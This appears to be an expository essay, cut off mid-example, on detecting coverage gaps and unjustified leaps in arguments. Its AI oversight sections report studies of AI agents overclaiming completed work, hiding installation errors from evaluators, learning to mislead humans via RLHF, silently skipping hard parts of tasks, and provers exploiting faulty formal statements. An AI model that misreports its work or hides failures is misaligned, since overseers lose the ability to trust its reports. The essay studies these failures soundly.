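# Finding missing support and unjustified leaps in arguments when the judge sees only what is presented

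## What can be missing from an argument whose every statement is true?

An argument gives reasons for believing a conclusion. People depend on arguments most when they cannot inspect the matter themselves. For example, a regulator reads a manufacturer's case that a reactor is safe, or a programmer reads an AI system's account of the work it did overnight. These readers see only what somebody else chose to show them. They can check every statement, find each one true, and still accept a false conclusion, because the statements together did not sufficiently support it. Logicians and safety engineers have studied this failure for decades. It now also matters for training and supervising AI systems, because the people responsible often cannot check all of the systems' work.

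### Truth and sufficiency

The *presenter* is the person or AI model that puts an argument forward and chooses what goes into it. The *judge*, or verifier, decides whether to accept it. Sometimes a *critic*, also a person or model, looks for flaws and reports them to the judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes an argument as premises, a conclusion and an inference from the premises to the conclusion, and a long argument as having layers, in which intermediate conclusions become premises for further ones. A *subclaim* is any statement, at any layer, that the presenter offers as part of the support for a conclusion.

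A software company supports phones, tablets and laptops. Its engineers want to release an update, and they tell the release manager that it is safe on all supported devices. Their two subclaims are that the update passed every test on phones and that it passed every test on tablets. Both are true, but nobody mentions laptops.

The manager, as judge, must check both truth and *sufficiency*. Checking truth means opening the test logs and confirming that the phones and tablets passed. Checking sufficiency means asking whether the subclaims, if all true, establish the conclusion. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* makes the same division and says that an argument's strength depends on its premises and, separately, on the inference from them.

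In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin imagined a challenger who asks two questions about a claim, as Hitchcock and Verheij recount in their *Introduction* (2006) to a volume on Toulmin's model. The challenger asks "What have you got to go on?" to get the facts, and "How do you get there?" to get a reason why those facts support the claim. Toulmin called that reason a *warrant*. Presenters often leave it unstated. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) gives the example of a person who hears a knock and concludes that a friend is very likely at the door. The knock supports that conclusion only with the warrant that the friend was due at that hour.

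How much support is enough varies from field to field. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set a strict standard for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that people can trust a system to behave as it should. They want every step to be deductive, so that true subclaims guarantee the claim above them. They say engineers who cannot manage that should acknowledge the gap and give it special attention. Some logicians object that this standard is too narrow for ordinary reasoning, where good reasons often make a conclusion plausible without guaranteeing it. The engineers' argument falls short on either view.

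### Four kinds of omission

Presenters leave things out of every argument, and most of these omissions are harmless. Four cases should have separate names because they need different repairs.

The missing laptops are a *coverage gap*, a part of the conclusion that no subclaim supports. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers often work through a list of components or hazards and then draw a conclusion about the whole. This step needs evidence that the list is complete and that the claim about the whole divides into claims about the items. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore add a "side claim" to the engineers' argument that phones and tablets are the only supported devices. Writing this down lets the manager see that it is false. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) draws a similar line between adequacy, where a certain object has the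 desired property, and completeness, where every object of that type has it. The engineers have shown adequacy for phones and tablets, but their conclusion claims completeness.

A little probability makes the gap visible in another way. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence by how well it discriminates between a claim and its negation. One measure they discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

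[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Let c be "the update is safe on laptops" and let e be the clean results for phones and tablets. If laptop faults arise independently of faults on other devices, the two probabilities are equal and the measure is zero. If the devices share some code, a laptop fault makes clean results elsewhere slightly less likely. With invented values of 0.95 and 0.85 the measure comes to about 0.06, which is still very weak evidence.

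Now suppose the engineers also test laptops and every device passes, but the tests only checked whether a device starts up after the update. An update can delete the owner's files and still leave the device running. The engineers have made an *unjustified leap*, a step whose conclusion does not follow from what came before it. Testing more devices in the same way would not help. They need either different tests or a warrant, some reason to think that a device that starts up is safe in other respects. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a user complained of missing database tables. An AI coding agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and reported that this ensured the tables would exist. The agent had made the change, but the routine discarded every command it received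 because each one began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server.

An argument can also omit *contrary evidence*. Suppose the engineers had tested all three kinds of device thoroughly enough to make their conclusion reasonable, but did not mention one customer's report that the update wiped a tablet. Every subclaim would still be true. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow two terms from philosophy for these problems. An undercutting defeater, such as the lack of laptop tests in the earlier example, exposes inadequate support for a claim, while a rebutting defeater, such as the wiped tablet, is evidence that the claim is false. A judge who follows each step from subclaims to conclusion may notice the missing laptop tests, but can't learn about the tablet that way. Partly for this sort of reason, the logician Ralph Johnson holds that arguers owe their audience answers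 to likely objections as well as reasons in favour.

The engineers also never state that a tablet is a device. This is a *harmless omission*, which any competent reader fills in correctly. Ordinary arguments would be tedious without such omissions. Someone who says you should take an umbrella because heavy rain is forecast does not explain what umbrellas do. Readers often fill in what is missing by following what logicians call the principle of charity, supplying whichever unstated premise makes the argument strongest. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a reader can make any argument valid by adding the premise that its conclusion follows from its stated premises. An omission is therefore not harmless just because some statement would fill it. A charitable manager might fill the engineers' gap by guessing that laptops behave like tablets. An omission is harmless only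 if the missing statement is true and the reader has good grounds for it.

### Why a missing statement is hard to find

A harmless omission and a coverage gap can look identical on the page. If the company had stopped supporting laptops last year, the engineers' list would be complete as written. To tell the two apart, the manager has to know which devices the company supports, and the argument doesn't include that information.

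This is why checking sufficiency is usually harder than checking truth. If the sentence about tablets is false, the manager can open the log and find a failed test. But no sentence mentions the missing laptop tests. To find them, the manager must start from the conclusion, work out from other knowledge what "all supported devices" covers, and compare that list with the subclaims. A manager who also forgets laptops won't notice the gap. Twenty statements need twenty checks, but a judge can always think of something else that a safety argument might have covered, such as older models, low batteries or interrupted downloads, and many of these will turn out not to matter.

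Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking gaps in the argument's diagram. When a step falls short, a software tool can attach an unsupported side claim reading "something missing here" and leave it in the diagram until somebody deals with it. This helps people remember a gap they have already noticed.

Judges sometimes rule on whether an argument adequately supports its conclusion. In a February 2026 risk report, the AI developer Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This is weaker than finding that the conclusion is false. In their study of AI work reports, Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from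 claims that go further than the evidence, and they note that a gap in support does not by itself make a claim false.

### Why AI oversight raises the problem

Developers train many AI models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If the evaluators see only part of what the model did, training rewards the model for how that part looks.

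*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant tries to install some software and the installation fails. The assistant can leave the error message in the log or redirect it to where the user will not see it. An evaluator who sees a log with no errors cannot tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failure. An evaluator who assumes nothing failed will prefer that log to one with an error, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

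Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and G_obs(s) the value that the evaluator expects after seeing only the visible part. The overestimation error is max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)). Lang and colleagues prove a general result for settings in which the same events always look the same to the evaluator. If training on approval leads to suboptimal behaviour there, the model will increase this error on average, sacrifice something to make a good impression, or both. The proof does not assume that the model intends to deceive. The discrepancy between the two values disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic.

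An AI presenter in the engineers' place would face the same incentives. It may lose approval if it writes that nobody tested the laptops, but leaving them out carries no penalty unless the judge notices. Experiments suggest that models respond to such rewards. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares training on an imperfect reward with training on actual correctness, in question answering and programming. Human approval and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong work both rose much more under the imperfect reward.

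Recent models often leave coverage gaps, at least on demanding tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked twelve models to review collections of files, for instance to audit a billing service for security problems. Each collection was small enough for the model to take in at once, but in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the model left at least one file unread. The model falsely claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, did not disclose the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. These proportions varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 59% of its incomplete reviews and admitted the gap in the rest, while Grok-4.6 made a false claim in 9.8% and did not disclose the gap in 65.9%.

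A false claim of completeness is a *commission*, which a judge with access to the activity log can refute because it appears in the text. Silence is an *omission*, and a judge who only checks statements will pass it. Both can conceal real failures. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and reviews that falsely claimed completeness missed 58.2% of them. Silent reviews missed 42.0%, and runs that opened every file missed 32.4%.

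They designed the scenarios to make it hard for a reviewer to be thorough, so the rates should not carry over to easier work. But false or unsupported claims are also common in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues found at least one in 37.24% of 435 work reports from real programming sessions.

The cause is less certain than the behaviour. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may rate an honest admission of partial coverage below a claim of completeness, but they did not test this. Ryan Greenblatt found that Anthropic's models tended to skip the trickier parts of long assignments without mentioning it. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt tentatively blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. When Greenblatt asked a model directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied at once that it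 had not.

*Debate* is a proposal for giving somebody a reason to raise such points. In the version described in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI models argue before a human judge, and each gains only by winning. In the paper's example, one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds better until the first model points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each model supplies a fact that the judge lacked, because doing so helps it win. An opponent of the software engineers would likewise gain by bringing up laptops. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper presents as something to test.

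A judge can catch every gap by rejecting every argument, so any procedure for finding gaps needs two measurements. The *detection rate* is the share of flawed arguments that the judge flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound arguments that the judge flags. Suppose that 10 arguments in 100 have a gap, and that a suspicious judge flags 90% of the flawed ones and 30% of the sound ones. That judge raises 36 objections, of which 27 are wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive caution in engineering leads presenters to stuff their cases with unnecessary evidence and reviewers to turn down good systems. We therefore need to know what makes a judge notice missing support and how many false alarms come with it.

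## How does a conclusion come to claim more than its support shows?

A *scope mismatch* occurs when a conclusion covers more cases, conditions or people than its support does. The engineers made this mistake when they tested phones and tablets and then vouched for every supported device. Most scope mismatches take one of a few familiar forms, and a judge who knows them can test for them without any hint that something is missing.

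### Familiar forms and how to test for them

Suppose somebody tries to prove that the square of every real number is greater than zero by showing that positive numbers have positive squares and that negative numbers do too. Both subclaims are true, but the proof has an *incomplete case split* because it omits zero, whose square is zero. To test for this, a judge can write down the unstated claim, here "every real number is positive or negative", and look for a counterexample. Boundaries such as zero are good places to start.

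Other arguments check some *special cases* and then assert the general claim. Take the formula n² + n + 41. It gives 41 at n = 0, 43 at n = 1 and 47 at n = 2, which are all prime numbers. It goes on giving primes up to n = 39, where the value is 1601. Somebody who had worked out all forty values might well feel sure that the formula always gives a prime. But at n = 40 the value is

40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41 = 1681

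which is not prime. Forty true subclaims have left the universal claim false, and a judge who rechecked all forty would find no mistake. The one uncovered case settles the matter, and anyone can check it in a minute. Evidence of this kind, which lets a judge confirm a flaw without re-examining the whole argument, is a *witness*.

To test an argument from special cases, a judge can ask which part of it applies to a number that nobody has tried. None of the forty calculations does. A judge who asks this will probably look at the formula and may notice that if n is a multiple of 41, 41 divides every term and therefore the total. Number theorists can explain the run of primes, but their explanation covers only values up to n = 39.

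A presenter can also *mistake a sample for a population*. Doctors try a drug on 400 adults under 65 and it helps most of them. A newspaper then reports that the drug helps people with the disease, many of whom are over 80. The judge should ask who could not have been in the sample, and whether those people might respond differently. A bigger trial with the same age limit would not show how older patients respond.

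Sometimes the sample is fine but the test conditions differ from the conditions of use. For example, a company measures a battery life of ten hours at room temperature and advertises ten hours, but skiers find that the battery runs out by lunchtime in the cold. The judge should list what the testers held constant and ask which of those conditions will vary in use.

A conclusion can claim more than its support shows when an argument *swaps "for every" and "there is"*. If every lock in an office building has a key that opens it, it does not follow that one key opens every lock, because different locks may need different keys. People easily miss the swap, partly because "there is a key for every lock" can mean either claim. Suppose a security team has ten filters and shows that each of fifty known attacks fails against at least one of them. The team has not shown that any single filter stops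 all fifty. A judge can test the stronger claim by asking the presenter to name one filter before the judge chooses an attack.

Lastly, a *formal theorem* can be weaker than the plain-language claim attached to it. Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The check confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes how an AI tool translated an inequality containing n^(3/2) into Lean. Lean evaluated 3/2 as whole-number division, which rounds down to 1, so n^(3/2) became n. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, quickly proved the wrong inequality. The translation had compiled without errors and "looked" right, and Tao blamed himself for not reviewing it carefully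 enough.

The test in this case is to translate the formal statement back into plain language, one definition at a time. An unexpectedly easy proof is a warning sign, but Tao notes that automated tools may not notice it as a human would. He expected the mistake to surface anyway when someone tried to use the inequality in the larger proof. This safeguard works only for intermediate results, because no later step would expose an error in the statement of the final theorem.

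### A setting where a rule guarantees coverage

In a few settings, a fixed rule divides the claim into parts, so the judge doesn't have to search for missing cases. One example is the *sum-check protocol*, a method from theoretical computer science for verifying a long sum without adding it up. Georgetown University's *Lecture 3* describes the general method.

Let f(x, y) = x + 2y + xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are f(0,0) = 0, f(0,1) = 2, f(1,0) = 1 and f(1,1) = 4, and they add up to 7. The prover, who is the presenter here, claims this total. The prover then leaves x open, adds over y alone, and sends the result:

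g(X) = f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) = X + (2X + 2) = 3X + 2

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 5 = 7. The value g(0) covers the two cases with x = 0, and g(1) covers the two with x = 1. Since x has no other possible value, the sum includes every case. The prover cannot omit x = 1, because the verifier's rule requires g(1). If g is the right polynomial, the total must be 7, so g(0) and g(1) are sufficient support for that total.

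A dishonest prover can still pass the check by claiming a total of 8 and sending 4X + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 6. The verifier therefore picks a random number for x, say 5, and makes the prover justify the polynomial's value there. Both sides calculate modulo a large prime, so x can take many values besides 0 and 1. The dishonest polynomial gives 22 at 5, so the prover must now defend the claim that f(5,0) + f(5,1) = 22, although these values are 5 and 12, which add up to 17.

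The true polynomial for this second round is 5 + 7Y. The prover can send 5 + 12Y instead and pass again, since 5 + 17 = 22. But then the verifier picks a random number for y, say 3, and computes f(5,3) = 26 directly from the formula. The dishonest polynomial gives 41, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The random choice works because two different lines cross at most once. The polynomials 3X + 2 and 4X + 2 agree only at X = 0, so the verifier misses the first false claim only if it picks 0. For a sum over ℓ variables, with degree at most d in each, the chance of accepting a false total is at most dℓ/|F|, where |F| is how many numbers the verifier can choose from. In this example d = 1 and ℓ = 2, so with a prime near one million the chance is at most about two in a million.

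The limit on degree is essential. *The Sum-Check Protocol* explains that without it, a cheat could send a polynomial that is wrong at 0 and right almost everywhere else. The random check would then almost never find the lie.

Adding four numbers would be quicker than this. But with fifty variables there are about 10¹⁵ values to add, and the verifier still needs only fifty rounds and one evaluation of f.

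Nobody has a comparable rule for the claim "the update is safe on all supported devices". The sum-check verifier has the formula, the possible values of each variable and the degree limit before the prover sends anything. In an ordinary argument, the presenter usually chooses the categories, and a word like "safe" has no agreed list of parts and no total for them to match.

Spot checks are also weaker for arguments in ordinary language. A false total forces the prover's low-degree polynomial to be wrong almost everywhere, so one random probe will nearly always find the error. But an update that fails only on laptops may work on everything else, so a random check could miss the failure. Spot checks of the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime would also find no error if the judge drew them from the first forty values.

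### How often AI models overreach

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, measured two of these faults separately. They commissioned 200 new problems from Olympiad-level medallists for a test called IneqMath, which they gave to 29 models. For each problem, the model must find either the best constant in an inequality or the correct sign between two expressions, so the final answer is easy to mark. They prompted the models to use clear, rigorous and logically sound steps.

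Four more graders, each built on a language model, then examined the steps. One looked for *toy cases*, such as a claim that an inequality holds for all positive numbers because it holds for a = 1, b = 2, c = 3. Another looked for *logical gaps*, such as an optimal bound stated without a derivation. The other two looked for unjustified approximations and arithmetic errors. On solutions that people had labelled, the toy-case grader was right 91% of the time and the logical-gap grader 96%, though AI graders can also miss gaps.

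On average, 59.7% of solutions failed the check for toy cases and 85.0% failed the check for logical gaps, but only 6.8% had arithmetic errors. The models reached the right final answer 43.0% of the time but passed all five graders only 5.0% of the time. So most of the right answers had inadequate support, which grading only the final answers would have missed.

Several newer models have taken the test since. The IneqMath leaderboard gives these results, with the original average for comparison:

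| Model and token limit | Right final answer | Toy-case fault | Logical gap | Passed all five graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 29 models, average | 43.0% | 59.7% | 85.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 (10,000) | 47.5% | 75.0% | 91.0% | 5.5% |
| Grok 4 (40,000) | 76.0% | 43.0% | 86.0% | 8.0% |
| o3-pro (40,000) | 68.5% | 4.5% | 26.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 (30,000) | 66.5% | 4.5% | 31.0% | 47.0% |

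The best of these models rarely argued from examples, but more than a quarter of their solutions still had a logical gap. Grok 4 had the most right answers of any model on the leaderboard, but also one of the largest differences between how often its answers were right and how often its reasoning supported them. The token limit, which caps how much a model can write, makes some comparisons unfair. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 7.0% of the problems correctly with a limit of 10,000 tokens and 68.0% with 30,000. As of February 2026, the leaderboard had no model released after August 2025, so the strongest current systems probably do better than these rates.

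Unlike mathematics, research summaries have no agreed standard for what counts as enough support, but a reader can at least compare a summary with the original. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their originals, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

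Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary can broaden a result. The most common was dropping the quantity, so that a finding about some participants becomes a *generic* such as "parental warmth is protective". A summary can also change the past tense to the present, which turns a report about one sample into a general claim, or it can turn a description into a recommendation.

Some models often broadened results when summarising them. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one. Telling it to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 80. Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B contained broad conclusions 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the original texts, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by the three Claude models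 did not differ significantly from the originals. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero made broad conclusions 76% less likely than at 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human experts who had summarised the same medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, so summarising doesn't require overgeneralising.

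Peters and Chin-Yee compared claims with the original text and did not ask whether the broader claims were justified. Their method counts a change from "reduced" to "reduces" as an overgeneralisation, even though a drug that reduced deaths in a good trial may well reduce them in general. The figures therefore measure how often models widened a claim, and only some of those wider claims will have lacked support. The newest models in the study, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025.

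### Computer-checked proofs of narrower statements

A proof in Lean removes nearly all doubt about the individual steps, but the theorem it proves may not be the one people wanted. This concern came up repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 with the Erdős problems, a set of more than a thousand questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that Thomas Bloom collects on a website.

In November 2025 Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, produced a Lean proof for problem 124. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, a co-founder of Harmonic posted that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute". In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread Anh Nguyễn started on a Lean forum, Bloom agreed that the proof was correct and that it settled a question Erdős had asked in at least one place. But Erdős had asked two versions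 of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one in the original paper. Tao, whom Mindplex quotes, said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem follows from a known result.

Aristotle's proof of problem 480 had a different flaw. The mathematician John Baez reports that the system found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement. For problem 124, the formal statement matched a question that Erdős had asked, so a careful translation back into English would not have exposed the mismatch unless the reader also knew about the other version.

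Counting solved problems raises the same difficulty. A team led by Tsoukalas ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. A fifth now counts as solved, although "density" in its statement has several readings and one of them remains open. The agent settled two of the three parts of the sixth problem and only a variant of the seventh. Every proof was valid, but a report of nine solved problems would give more than twice the number the agent unambiguously solved.

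Proofs in ordinary language fail in the same way. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. An automatic check narrowed the answers to 212 candidates, and mathematicians could grade 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had intended. The other 50 relied on a different reading, which often made the problem trivial.

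The cause was usually a technical term with more than one accepted meaning, and nobody had given Aletheia the website's conventions. Feng and colleagues add that formal verification cannot help with this.

An audit suggests that faulty formal statements are common in the benchmarks developers use to test AI provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a computer could certify the defect, for example by producing a counterexample to the theorem or showing that its conditions contradict each other.

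These totals are not error rates, because the versions overlap and many warnings are false alarms. Automatic checkers also miss differences in meaning. In one problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe, the English version requires proving an inequality and finding when the two sides are equal. The Lean version omits the second part, so a prover gets full credit for proving only the inequality.

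Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried their system on conjectures from the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, and it resolved 44. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a person reviewed all 44 and found no faulty statement. *OEIS Open* still warns that some of the other conjectures probably have faulty statements and that these are likely easier to resolve.

That warning matters because faulty statements will then make up a larger share of a prover's successes than of all the statements it attempts. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 statements are faulty, and a prover resolves half of the faulty ones and 2% of the faithful ones. It resolves 25 faulty statements and 19 faithful ones, so more than half of its successes are spurious, even though 95% of the statements were sound. A judge should therefore check most carefully the statements that a system has proved.

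The most practical remedy is to settle the exact claim before anyone tries to prove it. Rute (2025) proposes in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that a trusted party write the formal statement of each open problem before anybody submits a proof. A program can then confirm that a submission proves exactly that statement. FrontierMath Erdős works this way. Its checker, Comparator, rejects a proof if the statement differs from the trusted copy or if the submission has altered any definition the statement depends on. Bloom chose the 68 problems and reviewed every statement that an AI had translated. Five AI systems attempted the problems with a budget of $300 each per problem, and GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% while the others resolved none.

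The score is low partly because the problems are hard. AI systems have fully resolved some famous Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Bloom and Adamczewski call those results a watershed.

Once the target is fixed, a person must still decide whether the formal statement means the right thing, and how long that takes depends on the statement. In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician describes receiving a 1,076-line Lean file written by an AI model. Confirming what the theorem stated and that the proof compiled took under five minutes, because the statement used only concepts from Lean's standard mathematical library. Few results are that easy to check. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow wrote that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches an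 arbitrary theorem in a new paper, even with an honest and cooperative author.

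## Why do people accept arguments with missing support?

People dispute what an argument states more readily than they ask whether its statements support the conclusion. Shaw (1996), *The Cognitive Processes in Informal Reasoning*, reports two experiments with newspaper and magazine editorials. In the first, readers objected to the truth of the premises and conclusions more often than to the link between them. In the second, readers were also better and faster at objecting to their truth than to the link.

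Some simple tasks made readers more likely to criticise the link between premises and conclusions. Rating how well the premises supported the conclusions helped, and so did rating how believable the premises and conclusions were. The effect of rating believability is more surprising, because that task seems to direct attention to truth rather than support. In the second experiment, readers who first identified the premises and conclusions made better objections to the link. All three tasks may work because they require readers to separate the conclusion from the reasons for it.

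Counting objections does not show how many flaws readers missed. Some editorials may contain more doubtful statements than doubtful links. To measure detection, researchers have to plant the flaws themselves.

### Planted flaws in AI explanations

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, did this with explanations written by an AI model. They took 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short description, from a set in which people had labelled the conduct acceptable or unacceptable. For each, they prepared one explanation that reached the labelled verdict and one that reached the opposite. Each of 800 participants read a single explanation.

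Park and colleagues left some explanations unchanged and altered each of the others in one place. To create an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the surrounding text so that it still read smoothly. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one. For a fabrication, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Participants then answered the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

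| Explanation | Participants reporting an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Fabrication | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The false-alarm rate is how often participants reported an error in a clean explanation. An omission raised error reports about 24 percentage points above that rate, while a contradiction or a fabrication raised them by more than 50. Participants didn't have to say what the error was, so some who reported one in an explanation with an omission may have been objecting to something else.

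People who missed a flaw also thought no less of the system. Their average ratings were 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, statistically indistinguishable from the ratings for clean explanations. Participants who reported an error gave average ratings of 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust.

The omission figure probably overstates how often people missed something that mattered. Two annotators checked a sample of the altered explanations and found the intended flaw in 95.8% of them. This confirms that a step was missing, but readers may have thought the step too obvious to need stating. The annotators also had trouble deciding when an omission counted as a flaw. Most of their disagreements about whether an explanation was clean were over a possible omission.

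Park and colleagues gave the same task to six AI models that can read images. The models flagged 30–68% of omissions, 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of fabrications, depending on the model. In a further test, the researchers asked for five judgments on each of 50 explanations of each type. All the answers about contradictions were correct. Only 28.4% of the answers about omissions were correct, and 58% of the omissions were missed in all five attempts. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the best available.

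Omissions were also the most common flaw in explanations that the same six models wrote, as judged by GPT-5.2. Readers may therefore encounter omissions more often than any other flaw, even though they noticed them least.

### Physicians who missed both kinds of error

An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage for errors that appear in the text. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which had serious flaws. One draft had the wrong name for a medicine, and another had outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. The other two missed emergencies, one by overlooking signs of a possible blood clot and the other by treating a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

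At least 65% of the physicians missed each flaw, whether the draft said something wrong or left out something vital. Between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited. Only five of the 20 noticed the problem in the reply about the child, and only one corrected all four drafts.

The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two kinds of flaw. Each kind had only two examples. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is about 43% to 82%. The categories also overlap, because the reply about the child both missed the emergency and suggested the wrong illness.

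But the tasks differed in ways that could explain the result. Park and colleagues' participants could find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and a fabrication by comparing a sentence with the picture. A physician reading outdated vaccine advice saw nothing on the screen that conflicted with it, and had to remember the current guidance. In that respect, the false statement was as hard to detect as a missing one. People may be good at noticing conflicts between things in front of them, and much worse when they must supply one side from memory, as they usually must to notice missing support.

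The physicians also had less reason to be suspicious than the people in Park and colleagues' study, who were asked directly about errors and shown explanations that mostly contained one. The physicians were editing 18 draft messages, 14 of which were fine, and Biro and colleagues suggest that seeing so many good drafts made them less vigilant. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

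### Whether the missing part comes to mind

Engineers use *fault trees* to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) used one to test whether people notice a coverage gap. Its tree of reasons why a car might not start had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism, and a last branch for all other problems. Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Another group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches.

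Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who see the full tree put 40 cars under those three branches and 10 under "all other problems". People who see the shorter tree should then put about 50 under "all other problems", because removing branches from a diagram does not make those problems less common. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people moved far too few cars into that category. Both students and mechanics made this mistake, although the mechanics knew what else can go wrong with a car.

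Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes that are missing from a fault tree. Without a branch to remind them of a cause, people may think of no examples and judge it to be rare. They may think of the cause but assign it to a remaining branch because the categories are ambiguous. Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

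To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the tree's cover story and observed separately how people thought of causes and how they sorted them. Failure to think of causes had a broad effect, and ambiguous categories added to it. Trust in the tree explained none of the shortfall, even though participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain. Deference to whoever presents the list is therefore a less likely explanation.

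*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased when they saw a shortened tree, but still did not fully adjust for what was missing.

These experiments leave open the possibility that people may realise something is missing but not know how much to allow for it. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested this with a task that has a calculable answer. A computer draws six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and the participant earns money for estimating their average. The participant sees one number and guesses whether the average is above or below 100. If the guess is "above", the computer then shows all the remaining numbers above 100, adding numbers below 100 only if it needs them to show three at this stage. If the guess is "below", it does the reverse.

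Suppose a participant first sees 130 and guesses "above". The other five numbers are 110, 130, 150, 50 and 70, so the computer shows the first three and hides the last two. The visible numbers average

(130 + 110 + 130 + 150) / 4 = 130

But the participant knows that there are six numbers and that the two hidden ones are below 100. Each must be 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average. The best estimate is therefore

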